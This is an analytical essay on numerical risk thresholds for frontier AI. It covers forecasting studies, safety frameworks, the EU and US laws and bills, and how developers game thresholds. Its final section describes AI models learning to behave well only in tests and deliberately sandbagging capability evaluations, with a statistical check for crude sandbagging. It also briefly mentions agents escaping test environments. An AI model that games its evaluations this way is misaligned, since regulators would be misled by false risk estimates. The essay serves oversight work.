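A second study found that forecasters could err in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices could use language models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with language models to complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of the others. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%,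 a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. After 65 of the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also said how their estimates would change if a future trial found more novices succeeding with AI. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. (This study also counted outbreaks that cause at least $1 trillion in damage.) If the risk rises in a straight line between the first two points, it reaches the hypothetical limit of 0.5% when 15% of novices succeed. A regulator could use that as a capability threshold and repeat the trial with each new generation of models to see whether they cross it. But with about 76 people in the AI group, 11 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 8% to 24%,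 so the regulator would need a larger trial or a lower threshold.

The forecasters disagreed by far more than that. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. The median of 0.3% is below the limit, but if the top quarter averaged 2%, the mean would be above the limit. A rule based on expert estimates therefore has to specify how to combine the estimates and who may sit on the panel.

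Jackson and colleagues say that calibrating such estimates against real outcomes is an unsolved problem. The novice trial offers a rare chance to do this, but it used models from mid-2025 and measured only one stage of an attack. Anterola and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the evidence on biological attacks was still too thin to support a numerical threshold. For now, figures like these seem good enough for choosing which safeguards to prepare, but not enough on their own for deciding whether a company may release a model.

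### The possible actions

Crossing a limit can trigger anything from a phone call to a shutdown:

| Mandatory action | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the board or regulator | Informs people outside the project before the decision | Doesn't reduce the risk by itself |
| Commission further tests, including by outsiders | Narrows the estimate | The risk continues unless the activity stops meanwhile |
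| Get permission to proceed | Takes the final decision away from the team that built the model | The person giving permission may depend on that team's evidence |
| Add specified safeguards | Closes known routes to harm | May not suit a new kind of model |
| Restrict access | Keeps the model away from most potential attackers | Legitimate users lose out, and accidents in internal use can still happen |
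| Halt release, internal use or training | Stops the activity that causes the risk | Expensive, and thieves can still steal the weights |
| Withdraw a released model | Ends its use through the developer's servers | Impossible once people have downloaded the weights |

The action has to match the way the harm would happen. If the estimate is high because thieves might steal the weights, restricting customer access achieves little, so the developer should improve its security instead.

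Caputo and colleagues distinguish between letting companies choose their safeguards and prescribing them. They imagine a technique that makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model and costs $500,000. If risk falls in proportion, a developer whose risk is 20% above its limit could comply by using two such independent techniques for $1 million (1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.97), or find something cheaper. Letting developers choose gives them a reason to invent better safeguards, but the regulator has to trust the claimed 10%. Caputo and colleagues think prescribed safeguards may be better while the science is immature, and that some, such as protection against theft, may be worth requiring whatever they cost. They add that if attackers can remove a safeguard, an extremely capable model may remain too dangerous to deploy whatever other safeguards the developer adds.

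In June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Shortly before the suspension, the median expert in the institute's survey had given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

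### Tiers and safety margins

With a single limit, a tiny change in an uncertain estimate can turn an unrestricted release into a ban. With several limits, the response can grow with the risk, as with the two British limits and ALARP between them. For example, a regulator could require notification above a mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, outside evaluation and restricted access above 1 in 10,000, and a halt above 1 in 1,000. The model in the lognormal example, with a mean of 5 in 10,000, would need outside evaluation and restricted access.

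These actions have to start early enough to work. If a developer begins building safeguards only when the risk reaches the limit, the risk will exceed it until they are ready. With risk growing at a steady rate, the developer should start when the estimate reaches

limit ÷ 2^(time needed for safeguards ÷ doubling time of the risk).

If the risk doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build, work on them should start when the risk reaches a quarter of the limit. Developers can reduce the delay by forecasting a model's capabilities before training and preparing safeguards for the tier they expect, as Caputo and colleagues recommend.

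Caputo and colleagues also want a buffer for measurement error, so that a dangerous model doesn't end up in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger where measurements are worse and in the higher tiers, where mistakes do more damage. If estimates can be too low by a factor of three, the developer in the example would have to start at a twelfth of the limit. But a regulator who already compares the 95th percentile with the limit shouldn't add this second factor, because that would count the same uncertainty twice.

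### Burden of proof and the condition for resuming

When an estimate is too uncertain to show whether a model exceeds the limit, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In the lognormal example, the 5th percentile is 1 in 10 million and the 95th is 1 in 1,000, with the limit of 1 in 10,000 in between. If the standard were 95% confidence, a regulator who had to show that the model exceeds the limit would fail, and so would a developer who had to show that it doesn't.

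For severe and irreversible harms, the developer should carry the burden of proof. It has the model and the usage data, and it can delay release while it collects more evidence, whereas nobody can reverse a pandemic. For small, easily repaired harms, the same burden would keep many useful products off the market for little gain in safety.

A halt also needs a condition for ending it. Otherwise the developer will argue from the first day that it has done enough, and the regulator will have no agreed standard for refusing. The simplest condition is that the same statistic, estimated by the same method, falls below the limit because of new safeguards or evidence. The level for resuming should be lower than the level for stopping, perhaps 1 in 2,000 for a halt that began at 1 in 1,000, so that small changes in the estimate don't repeatedly stop and restart the work. A fixed period, such as two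 weeks, is a bad condition on its own because it ends whether or not the risk has fallen.

### Limits on single actions

A developer can also apply a limit to each action an AI agent is about to take. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues explored this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before the agent acts, a separate system would estimate the probability that the action causes a specified harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, the system would look for a plausible but pessimistic theory and use its prediction.

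Suppose an agent wants to delete some files, and the system considers three theories:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are temporary | 90% | 1 in a million | 0.0000009 |
| The files are old backups | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000009 |
| A hospital is using the files | 1% | 10% | 0.001 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, about 0.1%, so a system with a limit of 1% would allow the deletion. A system that selects the theory with the largest product would use the third, which gives a 10% chance of harm, and block the deletion. The 2024 paper proves under certain assumptions that cautious predictions of this kind can bound the true probability of harm. Real systems have far too many possible theories to check, and a guardrail that leaves out the true one may miss the danger.

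A binding rule is much easier to accept here, because a mistaken block usually causes only a short delay and a person can review it. But false alarms add up over a long task. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 safe actions, a task with 500 actions has a 39% chance of at least one needless interruption. Missed harms add up too, so a limit on the risk of each action still needs to be paired with a limit on the total risk.

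OpenAI has introduced something similar for its GPT-6 Astra model, though without a published probability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the model's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the flagged action, while for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

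### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

Astra is also the best recent example of a company acting on a threshold, in this case a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

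On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests meant it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. Fiegerman (2026), in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, reports that the company paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. The company planned a broad release but restricted access to the strongest cyber tools. By 4 September, about a month after the pause, OpenAI had released Astra (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026).

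OpenAI was right in August to act when it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, 25 days before it concluded that the model was above it. If it had waited for that conclusion, staff would have kept working on a Critical model under weaker security.

The release decision is harder to judge because the framework sets no numerical standard for it. OpenAI may deploy a model above the threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are needed. Without a number defining "sufficiently", outsiders can't check whether the restricted release complied. A probability threshold would have required an estimate of how many serious attacks per year to expect with the safeguards in place, and a maximum to compare it with. On the day of the pause, chief executive Sam Altman already said that the company was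 working to make Astra generally available and hoped the delay would not be too long. The later assessment may still have been impartial, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to find its safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI says it also stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident in July and the early evidence about Astra's abilities. The pauses therefore followed a real breach and a capability finding, not an estimate that the probability of harm had crossed a limit. In late September, OpenAI also pulled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1, after what Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model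 release following widespread security worries*, describes as security concerns.

A breach is a clear trigger because people can recognise it without a risk model. But by the time it triggers a pause, someone outside the company has already been attacked. A limit on precursors, such as attempts by agents to leave their test environment per 1,000 agent-hours, might have stopped the work earlier if OpenAI was counting them.

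## Checking company frameworks and laws for numerical limits

OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra without stating how likely a serious attack was, because its framework sets no numerical standard for that decision. Most other companies' frameworks have the same gap, and so do the laws that rely on them. Six questions are enough to find it in any document:

1. What event counts as an occurrence?
2. How much harm must the event involve?
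3. Over how much use or time does the limit apply?
4. What is the highest acceptable probability or frequency?
5. What must someone do when an estimate exceeds it?
6. Who checks the estimate, and can they order the action?

The 1997 rule of thumb for American nuclear plants covers all six questions. AI documents often contain figures that can be mistaken for an answer to the fourth question. "More than 50 deaths" is an amount of harm, 10^25 operations is an amount of computation, and a 95% refusal rate is a test score. A document could contain all three and still set no limit on the probability of catastrophe.

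### Company frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The casualty figure is at least 40 times higher than the one in California's law, and the damage figure at least 200 times higher, but like the law's figures, they measure only severity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework therefore isn't much of a commitment.

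In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe. The document includes a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. However, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

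The other large developers also base their thresholds on what a model can do. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In its 2025 framework, Meta began with catastrophic scenarios and considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" one. This test is closer to a limit on harm, but it is still a yes-or-no judgment about capability.

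| Framework | Event that triggers action | Severity | Exposure | Maximum probability | Action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None | Safeguards before deployment, and during development if Critical | The company |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Model reaches a capability threshold | In words | None | None | Stronger security and deployment safeguards | The company |
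| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Model reaches a critical capability level | In words | None | None | Stronger security, and a safety review before release | The company |
| Meta, February 2025 | Model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | In words | None | None | Stop development | The company |
| xAI, August 2025 | Model answers a restricted query | Not set per answer | One test query | 1 in 20 | Do not deploy | The company |

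### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

xAI's 2025 framework is the exception because it contains numerical limits. Before deployment, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. To address loss of control, xAI also requires the model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe.

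The first limit has most of the parts of a probability threshold, and testing it takes few queries. If a model refuses 59 representative queries in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 such queries.

But the answer rate doesn't measure the probability of an attack. Suppose users send a model 10,000 restricted queries a month and it answers 4% of them, which complies with the limit. Those 400 answers may do no harm if the people asking are all curious students, but if even one is a good answer to a competent terrorist group, it could contribute to a catastrophe. The rate also doesn't reflect the quality of the answers, so a new model could have the same rate as its predecessor and be far more dangerous.

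People who want dangerous help can reword a request and try again, so the limit also doesn't mean that 19 out of 20 of them fail to get it. To convert the answer rate into a probability of harm, xAI would have to estimate how many dangerous people ask, how persistent they are, how much the answers help and how often an attack then succeeds.

The MASK limit is even harder to interpret. A model that lies in 49% of the test cases passes, and nobody knows how to convert a rate of dishonesty on a benchmark into a probability of losing control.

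### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

In December 2025, SaferAI published scores for 12 companies' frameworks, including those of the five companies above. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

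Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Companies generally used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. xAI scored low here despite its numerical limits, which makes sense because they don't specify how much harm the company would tolerate.

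SaferAI wants a framework to pair each measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard for safeguards. For example, if a model passes a certain score on a test of hacking ability, its filters might have to block a certain share of attacks. This uses a risk limit indirectly, so it works only if the company has stated how much risk it will tolerate. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the required safeguards are strong enough.

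A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four groups of criteria. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but this would do much less to supply the missing numerical limits.

The study also found that most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. A published probability would be of limited use at a company with neither, because nobody independent of the product teams would be responsible for checking it.

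The percentages deserve some caution. The criteria follow a risk management framework that SaferAI developed, so a low score partly means a company disagrees with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, that they assessed whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and that companies may do more or less than they write down. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the overall ranking because anyone can check whether a document contains a maximum probability.

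### Why companies prefer capability thresholds

The companies' main reason is that developers can test whether a model solves a hacking problem, whereas the Frontier Model Forum still considered risk thresholds too hard to estimate in early 2025.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues more broadly for starting with rough commitments. Research good enough to support mature risk management could easily take decades, he says, and AI is developing much faster than that. He therefore thinks companies should treat their "if-then commitments" (if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y) like an early version of a product, which they release, test in practice and keep improving. He accepts that such commitments are often vague and poorly justified, but suggests that critics might do better to focus on how often companies revise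 their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve open questions than on the lack of rigour.

This is a good argument for publishing a capability threshold before anyone can prove it is set at the right level, and an equally good one for publishing a rough probability. A company could announce that it aims to keep its contribution to the risk of a mass-casualty attack below 1 in 1,000 a year, give its current estimate as a range, and revise both the following year.

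Companies may also avoid numbers for the less admirable reason that a precise promise is easier to break. This matters more now that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework. The state could more easily enforce a promise to keep a risk below 0.1% than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, which would let a company defend almost any decision. Legislators are unfortunately using frameworks to hold companies to account, although SaferAI concludes that current ones work better as tools for companies' own learning.

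### The European Union

The EU comes closest to requiring a probability. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the safety chapter of its Code of Practice commits companies that sign it to estimating both for each systemic risk. However, companies may give these estimates in words, such as an "unlikely" catastrophe with "high" impact, or in numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

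Companies that sign the Code must also set acceptance criteria, which determine whether they can proceed with a model. These criteria use risk tiers that must be measurable and defined at least partly by capabilities. Including risk estimates in the definition is optional. A company must leave a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the Code lets it choose the acceptable level.

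Suppose two companies each estimate a 2% annual chance that their model will contribute to a major cyberattack. One accepts no more than 1% and delays its release, while the other accepts up to 5% and goes ahead. Both could be following the Code if they can justify their criteria to the regulator.

The Code is formally voluntary, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, but the European Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to it. The Act itself is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, require them to reduce a serious systemic risk, and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can use these powers without a probability estimate, but it could press signatories to give their estimates as a numerical range over a stated period, a format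 the Code already allows.

### State laws

California's SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above its cut-offs of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack. The cut-offs measure severity, and only the words "foreseeable and material" address likelihood. The definition sets no time period for the risk.

Lawyers could disagree widely about what these words require, and the law doesn't settle the question. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. One lawyer might argue that such a small chance isn't material. Another could point out that the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, twice the number in the statute.

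It also doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must stop. Large developers have to publish a framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI's researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as one. A 0.1% chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $1 million, the same as the maximum fine, so the fine would give a company that considered only money little reason to avoid a larger risk.

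The law could make a company's own numerical limit enforceable. If xAI still had its limit of 1 in 20 and deployed a model that answered 1 in 10 restricted queries, California could argue that the company had broken its framework. The state would be enforcing a test score chosen by the developer, but outsiders could at least verify it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and so has the same gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that Illinois's SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the core idea of making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. An earlier discussion draft in the US House of Representatives would also have required developers to address "catastrophic-risk thresholds" in a public framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer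 can satisfy such a requirement with a capability threshold.

States may still be able to stop a model through the general powers of their courts. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place. A judge would have to decide what is adequate without a numerical limit in any statute.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

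On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would give the federal government a formal power to block dangerous models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm above the cut-offs in California's law. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

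Independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and review developers and their models periodically. If they found an imminent risk of one of these kinds, they would have to notify the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department, but no other federal agency or official, could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. The text on Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* uses California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk". It also provides for licensed organisations to assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a phrase that again includes no figure. Side by side, the laws and proposals look like this:

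| Measure | Event | Severity | Exposure | Likelihood | Action | Who checks or orders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control | The developer's estimate | No fixed period | The developer's estimate, in words or numbers | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable; restrict or recall a model if ordered | The developer, then the European Commission |
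| California's SB 53 | Harm to which a model materially contributes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None | "Foreseeable and material" | Publish and follow a framework, or pay a fine | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | None | As in California | Publish and follow a framework, or pay a fine | State authorities |
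| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | As in California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, among other harm | None | "Foreseeable and material" | Undergo assessment; emergency shutdown | Licensed assessors and the federal government |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None | "Foreseeable, imminent" | Suspend the model | Evaluators report, Commerce petitions, a judge decides |

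"Imminent" describes how soon a harm may happen, not how likely it is. A model that adds a 5% chance of catastrophe every year has a 40% chance of causing one within ten years, but only a 0.4% chance in any given month. A judge who looked only at the next month might never find the danger imminent, and the same problem arises with weapons that take years to build.

Anthropic's earlier proposal used "imminent" differently. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) suggested in June that an agency might act if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards in place. If the risk was imminent, the agency could act faster, using provisional measures that would lapse if a court didn't uphold them. The October draft made imminence a condition for blocking a model at all.

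Critics mostly objected that the government would find the power too hard to use. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, said that the department would first have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The court would give the department's findings no deference and would have to consider the harm to the developer. This last requirement makes the missing probability more serious, because the developer could give the judge an exact figure for lost revenue while the department might have only an evaluator's opinion that the risk was "imminent".

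A judge could also confuse the strength of the evidence with the size of the risk. The department might prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The judge would still have to decide whether 2% is enough, because the draft's wording leaves that unclear.

The evaluators might not be very demanding either. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft sets no standards or licensing for them, and that they could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The 72-hour deadline also starts only when the assessment is complete, so an evaluator who noticed a danger in the first week of a two-month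 assessment would not yet be late seven weeks later.

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up much of what California and New York require. Calvin warned that the draft appeared to stop states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model. If it does, the Commerce Department's narrow power would replace broader existing ones.

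There is a reasonable case for a narrow power. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June lasted nearly three weeks and followed no procedure like the one in the draft. Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, said that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. A probability threshold could also help limit misuse, because officials would have to estimate the risk by a published method instead of just declaring a company's model dangerous. But they could still choose experts who would give them the answer they wanted.

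FRONTIER's rulemaking authority may matter more here than its definition of risk. Bullock describes such authority as very strong in FRONTIER and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's draft. Strong authority might let an agency add a time period and a maximum probability once the estimates are good enough, without waiting for another law from Congress.

Other critics wanted a lower severity threshold. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled fraud. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the Hugging Face breach would not have triggered anything, because it didn't cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That claim goes too far, because the power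 to block a model depends on the risk of future harm, and a smaller breach could be evidence of that risk. Anthropic also says the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had taken the thresholds directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said that the standard for blocking a model can't be so high that nobody uses that power, and that the company would revise the wording on state laws. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

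If a law lowered the severity threshold to five deaths but specified only a "foreseeable" risk rather than a probability, it could cover nearly every popular chatbot, because almost any model with hundreds of millions of users has some chance of contributing to five deaths in a year. The government would then have to choose which chatbots to act against. A limit of 50 deaths would raise this problem less often, but a judge would still need to know whether a 1% chance is enough.

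## Preventing the threshold from being gamed

If the law set a probability threshold, a judge would know whether a 1% chance is enough, but the developer would also have a reason to produce an estimate of 0.9%. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below a threshold. The survey also listed among the possible challenges Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

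A developer games a threshold when it lowers the estimated risk without lowering the actual risk. Most ways of doing this use true figures, so the developer doesn't have to lie.

### Changing what goes into the rate

Suppose a limit allows one unauthorised action per million agent-hours, and a developer's agents commit two in a million hours. The developer then has its agents spend another 3 million hours on trivial work, such as sorting old files on a machine with no internet access, without another unauthorised action. The rate is now two in 4 million hours, or 0.5 per million, half the limit, even though outsiders have suffered as many unauthorised actions as before.

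A developer can get around a per-release limit by splitting the risk across several releases. Ten releases that each carry a risk of 9 in 100,000 all pass a limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they carry a risk of about 9 in 10,000. This assumes that all ten stay available for the whole period their estimates cover, as open-weight models do. If each release replaces the last after a few weeks, the total is much smaller, so frequent updates aren't proof of gaming.

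A developer can also narrow what counts as an occurrence. If its agents broke into 12 outside systems last year but it counts only the four break-ins in which they copied data, the rate falls by two-thirds. Dropping a whole category of risk has a larger effect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. It also no longer mentions cyber operations, which the company had been assessing without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the policy doesn't explain the removal. They suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to result in catastrophe. That would be a legitimate reason, but unless the company publishes its reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether it removed these risks for that reason or for convenience.

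Moving the baseline is harder to spot because the company can cite a competitor's weaker safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some safety frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. Suppose company A's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, and company B releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 95%. A lowers its own standard to 95%. A third company then releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 90%, and A and B lower their standards to match. Company A now lets through 10% of dangerous requests instead of 1%, and each time it lowered its standard, it could argue that it was adding almost nothing to a risk that others had already created.

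### Choosing the evidence

A developer could stay below a threshold by choosing forecasters who give low estimates. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey on biological risks disagreed so much that a panel drawn from the quarter with the lowest estimates would put the risk at least 200 times lower than a panel drawn from the quarter with the highest. A developer could also lower the estimate less blatantly by leaving out scenarios. If the limit is 0.1% and five scenarios each contribute 0.03 percentage points, omitting two reduces the total from 0.15% to 0.09%.

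Developers can game tests in a similar way. Under the rule of three, an agent exactly at a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing the 3,000 clean runs it needs to pass. But a developer that restarts the test after every failure has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean record in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). It might then report the 3,000 clean runs and leave out the failed attempts.

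Weak elicitation also makes a model look less dangerous. It is easy to do deliberately and hard to distinguish from incompetence. Only seven of the 12 company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include plans to bring out a model's full capabilities during evaluations.

| Method | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding harmless exposure | Total hours grow much faster than hours of risky work | Count only hours in which an agent could cause the event, and limit the total number of events |
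| Splitting releases | Many small releases, each with its own estimate | Set one annual limit for everything the developer has in service |
| Narrowing the occurrence | Excluded incidents increase as counted ones decrease | Publish excluded incidents, and report under the old and new definitions for a year |
| Moving the baseline | The comparison is with a competitor's latest model | Fix the baseline to a date |
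| Choosing experts or scenarios | The panel's estimates are far below those of outsiders | Have the regulator pick the panel and publish every estimate |
| Stopping tests early | Odd numbers of runs, or gaps in the records | Register the number of runs in advance and log all of them automatically |
| Weak elicitation | Outsiders get much higher scores soon after release | Give outside testers the tools and budget that a serious attacker would have |

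### Boeing's assumptions and Volkswagen's software

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a manufacturer supply the assumptions as well as the calculation. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure rather than a catastrophic one. A major failure is allowed once in 100,000 flight-hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The classification also meant that the rule against single failures causing a catastrophe didn't apply, so MCAS could rely on a single sensor.

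The classification depended on pilots recognising and correcting the problem within a few seconds. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft described an earlier simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests also left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

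A single assumption can determine whether an estimated crash rate meets the limit. In an invented example, a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight-hours. If pilots fail to recover one time in 10,000, the crash rate is one per billion flight-hours, which just meets the limit. If they fail to recover one time in ten, the rate is one per million. The multiplication is correct in both cases, so a regulator who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

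Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did much of the certification work, which made it less likely that anyone outside the company would question the assumption. AI developers make a similar assumption when they count on a human supervisor to stop a misbehaving agent. An evaluator could test that assumption by staging incidents for ordinary staff who don't expect them.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests that regulators had designed. The tests ran a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the emissions controls fully on. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that some of the company's diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia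 University had discovered the discrepancy by driving cars on roads with portable measuring equipment.

An independent laboratory running the official test would have passed these cars too. AI evaluators therefore need questions that the developer hasn't seen, and some evidence from ordinary use. Secret questions don't stay secret for long if testers send them to the developer's servers, where staff can read them. Testers could use accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. They could also run the model on their own hardware, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights.

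### Models that distort their own tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. If all the examples used to train a model to avoid bad behaviour look like tests, the model earns as much reward for behaving well only in tests as for behaving well everywhere. The developer may then honestly publish a risk estimate that is far too low.

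A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities to appear below a capability threshold. Crude attempts are detectable. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing gets about 25 right by guessing, and has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting ten or fewer. A score of ten therefore suggests that the model knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But this check would miss a model that aimed for 25, because its score would match that of a model that knew nothing.

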